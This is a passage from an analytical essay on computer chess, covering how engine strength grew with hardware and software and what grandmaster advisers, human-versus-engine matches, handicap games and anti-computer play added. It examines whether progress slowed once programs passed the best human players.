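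The highest general estimate comes from Stockfish's own testing. *Useful data*, a page from the project's wiki, values a 1% increase in speed at 2.10 rating points in short games and 1.43 in longer ones, or about 146 and 99 per doubling of speed. The test conditions should push these figures up. The engine plays a near-copy of itself, which tends to exaggerate rating differences. Even the longer games are short by tournament standards, and the testers choose openings that reduce the number of draws.

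| Estimate | Evidence | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Belle, late 1970s | Same program at different depths, rated 1400 to 2000 | About 77 |
| Deep Blue's team | Planning estimate of 200 points per tenfold | 60 |
| Regan, about 2004 and 2014 | Accepted figures at the time | 50, then 30 |
| Neil Thompson and colleagues | Different programs, 1957 to 2019 | 73 |
| Hippke, Rebel 6 | Old program with 200 times the computing power | About 36 |
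| Hippke, Stockfish 8 | Same program slowed in steps | 14 at the top, 335 at the bottom |
| Stockfish's wiki | Near-identical versions in longer test games | 99 |
| Blass | Forum estimate for today's top engines | Almost 0 |

None of these results connects falling returns with the loss of human help. Houdini's gains, like Belle's, began to shrink far below grandmaster strength. They fell at every step as its estimated rating rose from about 1300 to 3200, with no sudden change around 2500 or 2850. Stockfish 8's gains averaged about 270 points per step below 2700 and about 100 from there to 3200, but they were too uneven to locate a sudden drop. The program's chess knowledge stayed the same in each experiment, so a shortage of advice from grandmasters cannot have caused the decline. A developer who relied on faster computers alone would see smaller gains with each doubling of speed at any level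 of play.

### Converting rating points into speed

Falling returns also change the meaning of a rating gain. If a doubling of speed is worth k points, an improvement of D points is equivalent to making the computer faster by a factor of

2^(D/k).

A gain of 50 points equals a 1.4-fold increase in speed when k is 99 and a 3.2-fold increase when k is 30. If programs kept gaining 50 points a year while k fell from 99 to 30, their ratings would rise in a straight line, but each year's gain would equal a larger increase in hardware speed than the last. Grace makes the general point that progress that slows on one measure always accelerates on another.

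A constant gain in rating points is therefore more impressive at the top, and a modest fall in the yearly gain need not mean that programmers are finding fewer or smaller improvements. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for measuring research productivity, uses a fixed conversion for Stockfish in which the gain in efficiency is exp(D/142.987), equivalent to setting k at 99.

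The conversion works only if D and k come from similar games. The developers' own tests showed a gain of 631 points from Stockfish 3 to Stockfish 13, while CCRL showed a gain of 379. With k at 99, the developers' figure implies an 83-fold gain in efficiency and CCRL's a 14-fold gain. Hippke's direct match showed a 32-fold gain, so both calculations are off by a factor of more than two.

### Draws and the limit of perfect play

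Draws can greatly reduce the rating gap between two programs. Suppose a new version wins 60% of its decisive games (those not drawn) against its predecessor. Without draws, it scores 60% overall and leads by 70 rating points. If half the games are draws, the lead falls to 35 points, and if nine in ten are draws, it falls to 7. As draws become more common, progress on a rating list could therefore appear to slow by a factor of ten even if each new version still wins 60% of its decisive games against the previous one.

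The 2014 TCEC final shows the effect. Komodo beat Stockfish 33.5–30.5, but Regan reports that only 11 of the 64 games had a winner. The score implies that Komodo won seven of those and lost four. The full score corresponds to a lead of 16 rating points. The 7–4 result in the decisive games alone would correspond to 97, but 11 games are far too few to trust that number.

Regan also estimated how draws limit engine ratings. If a human rated 2800 can draw one game in 50 against an engine, the engine's rating cannot exceed 3600. To reach 4000 against such players, it could draw at most one game in 500. Komodo and Stockfish were rated around 3300 at the time, and if they could already draw one game in five against any opponent, no player could be rated above 3700. His statistical model of move quality gave a limit of 3570 when he used Rybka 3 to evaluate the moves and below 3500 when he added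 Houdini. He also mentions a separate estimate of 4000 to 4500, based on diminishing returns.

In a comment on Friedel's estimate of a rating limit of about 4000, a ChessBase reader said he had calculated a limit of 3800 around 2010, based on the rise in draws with longer games and stronger engines. He now thinks 3700 may be more accurate. Stockfish 17.1 was rated 3792 on CCRL's blitz list in May 2026, so either the lower limits were wrong or CCRL's scale is too high to compare with them. We can't tell which from rating lists alone. There is better evidence that top engines are becoming very hard to beat. A contributor to *Doubling of time control* noted that Stockfish 12 had lost only 13 of 1,390 blitz games on CCRL, and 2 of 566 at a slower time limit, although its opponents were weaker.

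Testers reduce the number of draws by starting games from unbalanced openings. The Stockfish project's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that top engines often draw nearly every long game from the normal starting position, which hides differences in strength. An unbalanced opening gives one side an advantage that may be enough to win. The engines play it twice, swapping colours, so neither benefits overall. Equally strong engines may each win with the favoured side, but a stronger engine sometimes wins with that side and draws with the other.

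In one test on Fishtest, the network where volunteers try out proposed changes to Stockfish, the changed version won 9,128 games, lost 8,809 and drew 18,009, according to *Stockfish 30.12. versus SF16 (30.6.)*. Only half the games were draws, although the two versions were just 3 rating points apart. The openings produced most of the wins and losses, since one version won both games in only 42 of the 17,973 pairs, while each version won once in about 4,900 pairs. When opponents are close in strength, counting pairs shows superiority more clearly than the rating does. Stockfish 17.1 won nearly twice as many pairs as it lost against its predecessor, but gained at most 20 rating points.

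The size of a rating gain therefore depends partly on the openings, and a slowdown on a rating list that uses balanced openings may shrink or vanish with unbalanced ones. That would not happen if programmers had run out of improvements. Another check is to slow the newer engine until the score is level, because draws pull a score towards one half and so don't shift one that is already level. This method is less precise near the ceiling of playing strength, where a much slower engine may still draw almost every game and a wide range of speeds gives nearly the same result.

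## What strong players contributed to programs

Matches on equal hardware show that software kept improving long after 2006, but they don't show where the improvements came from. Developers' accounts are more informative about that. Strong players worked on evaluation functions, prepared opening books, pointed out bad moves and sometimes advised an engine during a game. Their work on evaluation stayed useful for more than a decade after programs passed the best humans, though developers increasingly used test games to decide which of their ideas to keep.

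### Deep Blue's grandmasters

Joel Benjamin became Deep Blue's main grandmaster adviser after beating a small version of it, Deep Blue Jr. Before the 1996 match with Kasparov, the team tested Deep Blue Jr. against three grandmasters. It beat Ilya Gurevich, drew with Patrick Wolff and lost both games to Benjamin, which helped convince the team that he would make a good consultant (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, *Deep Blue*, 2001). According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997), he worked full-time from August 1996 testing the machine and developing its chess knowledge.

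Deep Blue's evaluation function added up values for chess patterns, about 6,400 in 1996 and more than 8,000 in 1997. Some of the new patterns dealt with problems that had come up in the 1996 match or in test games against Benjamin. The team considered the search good enough and spent most of the time between the two matches on the evaluation. They created and tuned most of it by hand.

Among other things, Benjamin worked on Deep Blue's use of levers, pawns that can capture an enemy pawn and so open a line for the pieces behind them. He spent a lot of time forcing Deep Blue into closed positions, where locked pawns restrict the pieces, and trying to get it to use levers. Benjamin (2007), in *Wolff Morrow*, credits this work with the pawn move 26.f4 in the second game of the 1997 match, which Deep Blue won. Campbell and colleagues also describe the way Deep Blue valued rooks behind such pawns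 as critical in that game. A reader had told Benjamin that Fritz 10, a commercial program from a decade later, chose nearly all the same moves as Deep Blue in the game, but not 26.f4. Benjamin admits the team may have valued levers unusually highly to make sure Deep Blue played them, so this difference doesn't prove that Fritz lacked useful knowledge.

Search can find moves that people credit to human knowledge. Kasparov suspected that a person had chosen 37.Be4, another move in the same game. Schaeffer and Plaat explain that Deep Blue searched for about 15 minutes instead of its usual three, found a problem with its first choice and switched. By 2007, Benjamin's reader found that ordinary PC programs picked the move instantly.

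The team did not say how many rating points the grandmasters' work was worth, and the match results give only a rough idea. The improvement in Deep Blue's score between the 1996 and 1997 matches equals about 180 rating points. By the team's planning figure, doubling the speed would account for about 60 of these. The other 120 would have come from the new evaluation, the opening preparation and luck. If Kasparov had drawn the last game, which he lost after a well-known opening blunder, those three factors would account for only about 60 points.

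The Deep Blue team's judgement was also sometimes wrong. When they used an automated method to tune the values for pawn shelter (the pawns protecting a king), they found that their hand-set values were consistently too low. They raised the values before the 1997 rematch with Kasparov and saw some evidence of better play. So automated tuning could improve on values that people had set even when Deep Blue was at best about level with Kasparov.

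### Kaufman's work on Rybka 3

Larry Kaufman's work is a better test of whether strong players stop being useful, because he advised programs that were already stronger than any human. He had started in the 1960s, when the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hired him as the chess expert for Mac Hack, a program that reached a rating of about 1540. In Chessdom's *Interview with Robert Houdart, Mark Lefler and GM Larry Kaufman* (2017), he recalls writing the program's opening book and playing test games without his queen.

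By the time Kaufman worked on Rybka 3, an earlier version of Rybka already had a higher rating than Kasparov had ever reached. Kaufman was not yet a grandmaster. He earned that title by winning the World Senior Championship in October 2008, and in *Interview With an American Medallist* (Shahade, 2008) he describes himself as a player of about 2400 when he entered. His advice therefore helped improve a program roughly 500 points stronger than he was.

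Kaufman was responsible for Rybka's evaluation function. He received a file of terms, gave each one a number and added new terms where he thought something was missing. One new term covered queen-and-pawn endings, where a far-advanced passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop) matters more than extra pawns. To test a change, he played Rybka with it against Rybka without it. Most chess principles affect only one game in a few hundred, so a typical test took 100,000 games. At one second a game, that was just over a day.

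Many of Kaufman's beliefs about chess turned out to be wrong or unsupported. Chess players prefer to have fewer pawn islands (separate groups of pawns), but in his tests this hardly mattered. Knights on very good squares were worth much more than he had guessed. He told Quality Chess that he could find almost no support for the supposed advantage of a queen and knight over a queen and bishop. He had also expected that giving up material for faster development would work only against fallible humans, but the engines proved him wrong.

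Kaufman only needed to suggest terms worth testing, not to be right more often than Rybka. A few good suggestions could make up for many bad ones. The first premise of the argument leaves out the possibility that a program can play better than its adviser and still lack something the adviser knows.

In July 2008, Kaufman reported that a nearly finished version of Rybka 3 led Rybka 2.3.2a by 110 points after 900 games. Regan, in *The New Chess World Champion*, says that Kaufman's way of tuning the evaluation contributed to the gain. But the new version also made better use of multiple processors, and M ANSARI, in the TalkChess forum thread *Impressive Preliminary Results of Rybka 3 by Larry Kaufman*, thought this accounted for a lot of the gain. The lead was 105 points on four-core computers and 120 on Kaufman's eight-core machine. Better use of the extra four cores may explain the difference,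 but we can't tell from these figures how much of the 105-point lead came from better use of the first four. A match on one core would have measured the effect of the evaluation more cleanly.

In the same discussion, bob, who tested the engine Crafty, objected that matches against a predecessor exaggerate gains. That does not seem to explain Rybka 3's lead, because Kaufman measured an improvement of about 135 points in fast games against two unrelated programs, Deep Fritz 10 and Deep Shredder 11.

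### What Kaufman's judgement was worth

Kaufman went on working this way with Komodo, which he had started in 2007 with the programmer Don Dailey. Kaufman says in *About Komodo* that Komodo passed Rybka 3 within about two years of his leaving the Rybka project. ChessBase's *Komodo 8* describes the program's evaluation as a blend of automated tuning and Kaufman's judgement. The team left out terms that made no sense to him, even if they did slightly well in tests.

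There is a good case for considering a strong player's opinion when a test shows only a small gain. Even a test of 100,000 games has a margin of error of about two rating points either way, so if a strange new evaluation term appears to gain one point, the result could easily be luck. The player's opinion of whether the term makes sense is then additional evidence. That opinion should count for much less when a term gains ten points.

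Mark Lefler, who took over the programming after Dailey's death, said in the 2017 Chessdom interview that Kaufman always supplied the first numbers for a new evaluation feature and that they did not need much tuning. Kaufman was more modest in Nastasio (2019), *GM Kaufman speaks about his pet dragon*, saying that he had decided how to define Komodo's features but that tests and automated methods had gradually replaced his original weights. He thought Komodo was at least a thousand points stronger than him, mainly because it searched so much further ahead.

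These men were selling Komodo, so their praise for the grandmaster behind it deserves some scepticism. Kaufman's admissions that his weights were often wrong and that most of the program's strength came from search are easier to believe, because they don't advertise his expertise. Interviews like these are good evidence of who did what, but even the developers could only guess how strong Komodo would have been without him.

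Komodo can be roughly compared with its rivals, which generally relied on automated tuning, according to ChessBase. Kaufman thought in 2013 that two of them, Stockfish and Houdini, overvalued the queen. Yet the three engines were very close in strength in 2017, when Stockfish missed the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship by half a point. Komodo might have been weaker without Kaufman, but other teams reached the same level while relying less on a grandmaster's judgement.

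Kaufman's work is therefore strong evidence that players can remain useful after programs overtake them, but much weaker evidence that progress depended on their help. He was also an unusual adviser. His experience with chess programs went back to the 1960s, and by 2011 Dailey had taught him enough programming to make simple changes to Komodo himself. A stronger player without that background might have contributed less.

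### The end of hand-written evaluation

In November 2017, Kaufman told Chessdom that a self-taught chess program able to compete with Houdini or Komodo was "a fantasy". Before the end of the year, DeepMind announced that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish. In US Chess' *Understanding Engines* (2024), Kaufman called AlphaZero the first big breakthrough because a neural network had replaced "human-derived rules" for evaluating positions.

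Ordinary engines followed in 2020, beginning with Stockfish 12, which gained about 130 points. In November, Komodo's team released Dragon, which also used a neural network. According to Chessprogramming wiki, they expected it to gain 150 to 200 points, a forecast in line with Stockfish's result. If both figures are roughly right, the top engines gained more by no longer relying on hand-written evaluation than Rybka 3 had gained from all its improvements together.

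Some of Kaufman's chess knowledge probably reached Dragon's network through Komodo. He had defined the features that Komodo used to judge positions, and the developers trained the network on Komodo's own games and evaluations. ChessBase (2021) reported that for Dragon 2 they used a huge number of very fast games by Komodo 14. But Kaufman could no longer adjust his ideas one by one in the network. He had told Nastasio in 2019 that neural-network engines "know" things too complex to teach a standard engine, and that nobody knew what those things were.

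By the later of the two dates, hand-written evaluation thus lasted for 14 years after programs passed the best players. It ended because programmers found a better method, not because the programs had become too strong for Kaufman to advise. The engines became much stronger when they switched, whereas according to the argument, losing human advice should slow progress until something replaces it.

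### Opening books and bad moves

Grandmasters also prepared Deep Blue's openings. Benjamin did most of this work, with help from Nick De Firmian, John Fedorowicz and Miguel Illescas. Their book contained only about 4,000 positions, because a database of grandmaster games guided the machine elsewhere. They chose openings that Deep Blue played well, and it checked every position overnight. They prepared lines specifically for Kasparov, but Campbell and colleagues say that none of these came up in the 1997 match.

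Commercial programs also had opening-book specialists. Jeroen Noomen and Jiri Dufek wrote Rybka's book, according to *Rybka (Computer)*. When each version used its own book, Rybka 3 beat Rybka 2.3.2a 72–28, a lead of about 164 rating points, compared with 110 when both used the same short general book. A better book may have helped, but a 100-game match has a margin of error of at least 60 points, so luck could explain the whole difference between the two leads. Rating lists such as CCRL use general books, so a specialist's opening preparation would not raise an engine's rating there.

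By 2017, engines needed less help with openings. Robert Houdart, the developer of Houdini, told Chessdom that the top programs could play good openings from the first move, unlike those of 20 years earlier. As early as 2008, Kaufman was entering new opening books into his analysis software and letting Rybka correct them within a day or two. In 2019, he described a narrow remaining use for a special opening book, which a top engine would need in a human tournament to avoid drawing too often with Black.

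People could still find mistakes in programs that had become much stronger than they were. They usually looked in closed positions and endgames, and Kaufman told Quality Chess in 2013 that engines could still improve "a huge amount" in both. But developers could also find weaknesses by comparing their program's evaluations with another engine's. In 2017, Houdart noticed a game in which Komodo's evaluation showed a clear win for several moves while Houdini's did not. He planned to study it, much as Deep Blue's team had studied their machine's games against Benjamin.

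### Playing alongside an engine

A strong player who cannot improve an engine's code might still improve its moves. The grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky tried this in July 2014, when he and Rybka 3 played four games together against Stockfish 5. Each side had 45 minutes a game plus 30 seconds a move. Naroditsky's report, *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, gives ratings of 3290 for Stockfish and about 3050 for Rybka. At that gap, Rybka alone would be expected to score about 0.8 points in four games. The pair scored half a point, with one draw and three losses.

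Four games are too few to show that Naroditsky made Rybka weaker, but he clearly did not make up the difference between the engines. His account of the games explains why:

- In the first, he followed Rybka's top suggestion and lost a pawn for nothing. Later he rejected a better suggestion because he had stopped trusting it.
- In the second, he held a nearly locked position for more than 50 moves. Then, tired, he quickly played a move that Rybka had briefly preferred, and it lost.
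- In the third, he turned down a knight capture that Rybka correctly recommended.
- In the fourth, he ignored Rybka's objections to his favourite opening and got a worse position, but Rybka's top choice then allowed him to block the board completely. Stockfish's evaluation still favoured its own side, but it could only move its pieces back and forth until the game was drawn.

Naroditsky's only half point came from a blocked position that Rybka had helped him reach and Stockfish misjudged. In his three losses, he sometimes trusted Rybka when it was wrong and sometimes overruled it when it was right. A human partner has to know which moves to question, and this gets harder as the engine makes fewer mistakes.

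Supporters of human-engine teams are more optimistic. Kasparov has long promoted "centaur" chess, in which both players consult computers, and freestyle tournaments from 2005 allowed similar teams. In 2019, The New Atlantis claimed that such teams were better than any computer playing alone. It offered no match results, and a team that beat one year's engines might add nothing to the engines of a few years later. It also said that the best teams' members were not always very good at ordinary chess. If so, grandmaster strength was not essential, and the members' main skill may have been running several engines and comparing the results.

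Correspondence chess gives people much more time to do this. Kaufman told Nastasio that customers bought Komodo to help with these games and that their opponents would also be using top engines. A player who regularly wins under those conditions is probably better at using engines than the opponents are, but may not be better than an engine left to choose every move. Testing that would require games between the player assisted by an engine and the same engine alone, with equal hardware and time.

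### Chess skill and programming skill

Some of the people who improved chess programs most were not strong players. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2013), the interviewer says that Ken Thompson, the builder of Belle, had stopped playing chess in sixth grade. Dailey was rated around 1800, about 600 points below Kaufman, but wrote all of Komodo's code until 2011. According to Kaufman, Dailey also wrote one of the world's best Go programs while knowing almost nothing about Go.

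Chess skill did not help much with some of Komodo's hardest problems either. In 2017, Kaufman said that he and his colleagues had spent years trying to find out why Komodo could not search as deeply as Stockfish. Stockfish's code was public, and they had tried copying its methods. Nine times out of ten, an idea taken from Stockfish made Komodo weaker.

Komodo's team later added a mode based on Monte Carlo tree search, an idea they borrowed from AlphaZero. This search builds up statistics on different moves and spends more time on the promising ones. AlphaZero started with no chess knowledge beyond the rules, but people had designed its network, search and learning method. A program that plays better than every grandmaster can still depend on its programmers for ideas like these.

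## Games between programs and people

Strong players could also help programmers by playing against their programs. Games with equal time for both sides became much less helpful after about 2005, because people almost stopped winning them. However, there had never been enough of these games to guide much of the programmers' work, and a handicap can make games close again.

### Matches from 2002 to 2006

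After IBM retired Deep Blue, other programs challenged the best players. Kramnik met Deep Fritz in Bahrain in 2002. According to Newborn, Kramnik won the second and third games, lost the fifth and sixth, and drew the match 4–4. In his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's *Man Versus Machine* (2018), Kramnik recalls blundering a piece in his first loss and sacrificing material in his second because he was leading the match. The next year Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior in New York, winning the first game and losing the third.

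People did much worse against programs from 2005. Adams, then seventh in the world, lost 5.5–0.5 to Hydra, and ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005) describes his one draw as saved from an essentially lost position. That November, Hydra, Junior and Fritz beat three grandmasters 8–4 in Bilbao, as ChessBase's *Throwback Thursday* (2024) recounts. *Learn to Play Chess* counts five wins for the programs, six draws and one loss, to Ruslan Ponomariov. In 2006 Kramnik lost his second match with Deep Fritz 4–2 without winning a game.

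| Match | Human wins | Draws | Program wins | Program's lead implied by the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kramnik–Deep Fritz, 2002 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Kasparov–Deep Junior, 2003 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Adams–Hydra, 2005 | 0 | 1 | 5 | About 420 |
| Bilbao, 2005 | 1 | 6 | 5 | About 120 |
| Kramnik–Deep Fritz, 2006 | 0 | 4 | 2 | About 120 |

People won three of the 14 games in the first two matches and one of the 24 games in the other three matches. The implied leads are very rough because the matches were so short. Sonas told ChessBase that Hydra's raw performance was above 3000, but he estimated it at about 2850 after adjusting for the small sample of six games.

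Preparation also explains part of the change. The grandmaster John Nunn pointed out that Kramnik had insisted on getting a copy of his opponent's program months in advance. Adams could not do this because Hydra was a machine, not a program he could install. But Kramnik also lost in 2006, and he thinks people had no chance by around 2010.

The chess writer Mig Greengard complained that the result against Adams was too one-sided to show how strong Hydra was. Hydra had won without needing extraordinary moves. But people using laptops had beaten it badly in a freestyle tournament, so a well-equipped opponent could find weaknesses in it. Greengard also doubted that Hydra's backers had much reason to keep paying for a faster machine if it was already beating top-ten players easily.

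### Why Sonas expected a deadlock

For ChessBase in 2003, Sonas collected 742 games that people had played over the previous fifteen years against programs that were among the top eight of their time. He found that the programs' performance rating, the rating that best fits their results against their opponents, had risen by about 30 points a year.

The recent gains came almost entirely from games against weaker players. Since mid-2001, programs had played seven events against people rated below 2550 and won at least four more games than they lost in each. Against players rated between 2550 and 2700, programs were doing no better than a few years earlier, and these players still scored 35% to 40%. Players rated above 2700 were drawing their matches. Sonas concluded that the top 200 players were maintaining their results against programs and might still be level with them in ten years.

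In Sonas's overall figures, published by ChessBase, programs had a performance rating against people of 2444 for 1995 to 1997, 2647 for 1998 to 2000, and only 62 points more for 2001 to 2003. If programs passed the best players in 1997, this looks like the slowdown that the argument predicts. Over the last three years, however, the top programs had gained about 200 points on the SSDF list. Sonas thought that gains against other programs counted for less against people. He reasoned that a program that looks 17 moves ahead has a big advantage over one that looks 15 ahead, but less of one over a person, who doesn't look that far. Programmers could also prepare openings against older programs, which would not help as much against a grandmaster.

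He also thought people were improving, partly by learning how to play against programs. If so, a flat score against grandmasters would not mean programmers had run out of ideas.

Sonas's forecast of a plateau, which extended about five years ahead, failed within two or three. His evidence from the best players came from short matches. A program with a 50-point lead would score only 3.4 out of 6 on average, so a drawn match does not rule out such a lead. The programs had also pulled away from everybody below the top 200. Sonas admitted that the group still able to match them might shrink to the top 100 or 50, but he did not see this as inevitable.

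His advice to grandmasters also offered only limited gains. He suggested making fewer sacrifices and playing shorter matches. Programs scored better in the later games of a match, probably because their opponents tired. Each change could help a player only once, whereas programmers could keep releasing stronger versions every year.

In a 2005 interview quoted by Müller and Schaeffer, Murray Campbell of the Deep Blue team recalled that people first expected progress in computer chess to tail off at a rating of around 2200, then 2400, then 2500. They redrew the graph each time a program passed the mark. Campbell thought the gains were slowing by 2005, but he expected ratings to keep rising for some time.

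### How much one game reveals

The third premise of the argument is partly a claim about statistics, so we can check it with the Elo formula. Ignore draws, and let p be the favourite's chance of winning. Adding one point to the favourite's lead raises p by an amount proportional to p(1 − p). The variance of a single result, which measures how much it depends on luck, is also p(1 − p). The information that a game gives about the rating difference is the square of the first quantity divided by the second. It is therefore proportional to

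p(1 − p).

This is largest when the players are equal and shrinks quickly as the gap grows. The last column of the table gives the number of games needed to measure the lead to within 50 points with 95% confidence.

| Favourite's lead | p | p(1 − p) | Games needed, compared with equals | Games for a margin of 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 1 | 185 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.183 | 1.4 | 250 |
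| 400 | 0.91 | 0.083 | 3 | 560 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 25 | 4,700 |

In 2022, a top engine was an estimated 665 points above Carlsen's peak rating. At that gap, a tester would need about 12 times as many games as between equals to measure the engine's strength with the same precision. Games against people therefore do become less informative as programs get further ahead, but the loss is gradual. In 2006, when programs were perhaps 50 or 100 points ahead of the best players, a game against one of them was still almost as informative as a game between equals.

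Two tournaments that the program Shredder played in Argentina in 2003 show the problem. It scored 8.5 out of 10 in both, although the opponents in one were 120 points weaker on average. Sonas (2003), in *Computers vs computers and humans*, calculated a performance rating of about 2740 against the stronger field and about 2620 against the weaker one. Another half point in either event would have added about 80 points, compared with about 35 for an extra half point in ten games between equal players.

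The figures for large rating gaps are only approximate. Donninger, a statistician and the programmer of Brutus, argued in *Does Kasparov play 2800 Elo against a computer?* (2003) that the Elo model underestimates a much weaker player's chances. Sonas had noticed the same pattern in his own data.

A single game can be enough for a developer who wants to find a weakness rather than measure a rating. Even a very one-sided match may include a game that the stronger program loses. The grandmaster Andrew Tang scored only 4 points in 44 games against an early version of Leela Chess Zero, with one win and six draws, which corresponds to a rating gap of 400 points. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* traced a blunder by Leela to playing too fast, and estimated that thinking for a quarter of a second would have prevented it. Games that a program wins or draws can also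 contain mistakes, though a developer may need another engine to find them.

People never played enough games against programs for routine testing. Sonas's 742 games come to about 50 a year, while Donninger thought a programmer needed about 1,000 to confirm a single 10-point improvement. Even when grandmasters and programs were equally strong, programmers had to use games between programs for such tests.

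Games against people were harder to replace as a way of linking engine ratings to human ratings. From 1991 to 2000, the SSDF set the general level of its list using 337 tournament games that Swedish players had played against programs between 1987 and 1991. In 2000, it corrected the list by 100 points to match newer games against people. Such corrections are difficult when the games are one-sided, but programmers can still improve their engines.

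### Giving the person a head start

The day after Adams lost to Hydra, David Levy suggested a way to keep such contests interesting. The program could start without a pawn, and later without two, with the time limit adjusted to make the games fair.

ChessBase reports that Komodo 9 was unbeaten in more than 50 games in which it gave grandmasters extra material or free moves. In January 2016 it beat Hikaru Nakamura, then sixth in the world, 2.5–1.5. They drew the first two games, which Komodo played without its f-pawn, and the third, in which it gave up a rook for a knight. Nakamura started the fourth with three free moves and lost.

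The program was rated 3368 and Nakamura 2787. His expected score at that gap is about 3% in ordinary chess, but he scored 37.5% with the handicaps. Four games are too few to prove much, and the two ratings come from different scales. Taken at face value, though, these figures imply that the handicaps reduced the effective gap from 581 points to about 90 and made each game roughly seven times as informative.

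Komodo lost with larger handicaps. According to a 2020 report by Doggers, listed in the *‘AI chess’ directory*, the grandmaster David Smerdon beat it 5–1 when it played without a knight.

Versions of Leela can now give even bigger handicaps. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* (Gillen, 2025) charts the results of one of these bots in games on the website Lichess. It covers 14 handicaps, ranging from two knights or two bishops to the queen and both rooks. A player of almost any strength can therefore find a handicap that makes the games close.

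Gillen suspects that the figures overstate Leela's strength, and guesses that his estimates of its rating are a couple of hundred points too high. People who start winning tend to stop or take on a harder handicap, while those who lose keep trying. Leela moves quickly, and many opponents copy its pace and play worse than usual. One user also played more than a thousand of the games.

A tournament in November 2025 avoided some of these problems. Players at a Jerusalem chess club had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, with prize money for wins and draws, while Leela moved at blitz speed. Leela played without a rook and won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives Leela a performance rating of 2321. Kaufman, who wrote the report and ran the bots on his home computers, found that nobody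 beat Leela with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish. The players who beat Leela usually simplified to an endgame in which their extra material was decisive.

These games test a different skill from ordinary chess. If the program starts a rook down, every move may lose against perfect play, so it needs to choose moves that a person will find hard to answer. According to a comment on Gillen's post, the developers trained Leela for this against Maia, a set of neural networks that imitate human play. Before a change to its search, Leela played worse if it examined more than about a thousand positions, because it found the refutations of its best traps.

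The value of a handicap in rating points also depends on the players and the speed of the game. Against leading grandmasters at blitz, Leela without a rook had a performance rating of 2909, almost 600 points higher than in the slow games in Jerusalem. To measure a program's strength in ordinary chess from odds games, a tester would have to know how many points the missing rook was worth under those conditions. Comparing two versions of the same bot is easier, because the tester can give both the same handicap against similar opponents.

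By that standard, the odds bots have improved very quickly. Kaufman (2025) recalled in *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded* that he had at first expected the bot to compete with Lichess blitz players rated around 2400 while giving them a knight. By July 2025 it was easily beating them while giving two knights. But some of this improvement came from learning to exploit human mistakes, so it is weak evidence that engines are still improving at ordinary chess.

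The handicap bots had played more than a million games against people by December 2025, over a thousand times as many as Sonas had found. People can therefore still give programs plenty of close games, although developers have to train and tune a program specially to get the most from them.

### Closed positions and fortresses

People who beat programs often did so by choosing positions that programs played badly. Müller and Schaeffer list several weaknesses of programs from the early 1990s:

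- In closed positions, they failed to move their pieces behind the locked pawns to where they would later be needed.
- They often took a pawn even if this damaged their pawn structure or exposed their king.
- They did not recognise that a trapped piece would stay trapped.
- In quiet positions, they made aggressive moves that weakened them in the long run.
- Many endgames required plans that went beyond the depth of their search.

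Players tested these methods at the Aegon tournaments in The Hague, where every game was between a person and a program. David Bronstein, a former challenger for the world title, scored 11.5 out of 12 there in 1992 and 1993. He gave up a pawn and attacked the king, because the programs overvalued their extra material. This went against the usual advice to keep positions closed.

The statistics do not clearly favour one style of play against programs. In *How (not) to play chess against computers*, Sonas (2003) compared 30 players and found that those who often won by sacrificing material did worse against programs than their ratings predicted. Kasparov was at least 200 points below expectation. But programs did well in the French Defence, which players consider suited to slow manoeuvring, and badly in the sharper Sicilian. Sonas warned that he may have had too few games to establish the true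 pattern for openings.

Anti-computer play still worked after 2006, the later date for when programs passed the best players. In 2008, Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top engine, in a game with three minutes a side. He closed the position and twice gave up a rook for a minor piece (a knight or bishop), as Copeland explains in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw if both sides have made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Rybka took too many risks to avoid this draw and lost. So a game with equal time could still expose a serious weakness in the top engine.

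Odds games showed the same weakness. In one game against grandmaster Vadim Milov, Rybka started without its f-pawn and the position soon became closed. ChessBase's *The Milov vs Rybka handicap match* describes how Milov slowly built an attack while Rybka made delaying moves until it was too late. A fortress, in which the weaker side blocks every way in, causes a related problem. The program counts its extra material, but its search may not look far enough ahead to reveal that this material is useless. Naroditsky's draw with Stockfish in 2014 came from such a position.

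Programmers worked on such weaknesses. Müller and Schaeffer say that teams at the Aegon tournaments added knowledge about endgames and common middlegame patterns. The programs outscored the people for the first time in 1993, by 98.5 to 93.5. However, the line-ups changed every year, so we cannot tell from the scores how much the new knowledge helped. The patterns that Deep Blue's team added between the two Kasparov matches are better evidence that programmers fixed weaknesses. Komodo's team later concentrated on positional play because they thought top grandmasters still had better judgement there.

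A programmer could also avoid a weakness without fixing it. In *X3D Fritz*, Greengard annotates a 2003 game between Kasparov and a version of Fritz, and says that programs nearly always opened with the king's pawn against people because this tends to lead to open positions. Faster computers helped as well. Nunn concluded from Hydra's win over Adams that a program with enough computing power could play quiet, semi-closed positions very well.

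Leela now uses closed positions against people. In a 2026 blitz challenge, it gave up its queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela often blocked the board so that its opponents could not see how to win without giving material back. Titled players tried more than 400 games in total at the slower time limit, and only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong made a winning score, 20–14.

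## Training on human games and training by self-play

Programs can also learn from games between grandmasters, but the argument's second premise is that these games stop helping once a program finds better moves than the grandmasters played. Training experiments since 2017 support this for the moves, but the positions in the games are still useful. Engines kept getting stronger while their developers replaced human games with games between programs, so the premise can be true without progress slowing.

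### How programs used grandmaster games

When an opening position was not in its small hand-made book, Deep Blue used what Campbell and colleagues call the extended book, a summary of 700,000 games. For each move in a position, the summary took into account how often players had chosen it, how strong they were and how they had scored. Deep Blue added a bonus to moves with a good record and then searched as usual, so it could still reject a popular move.

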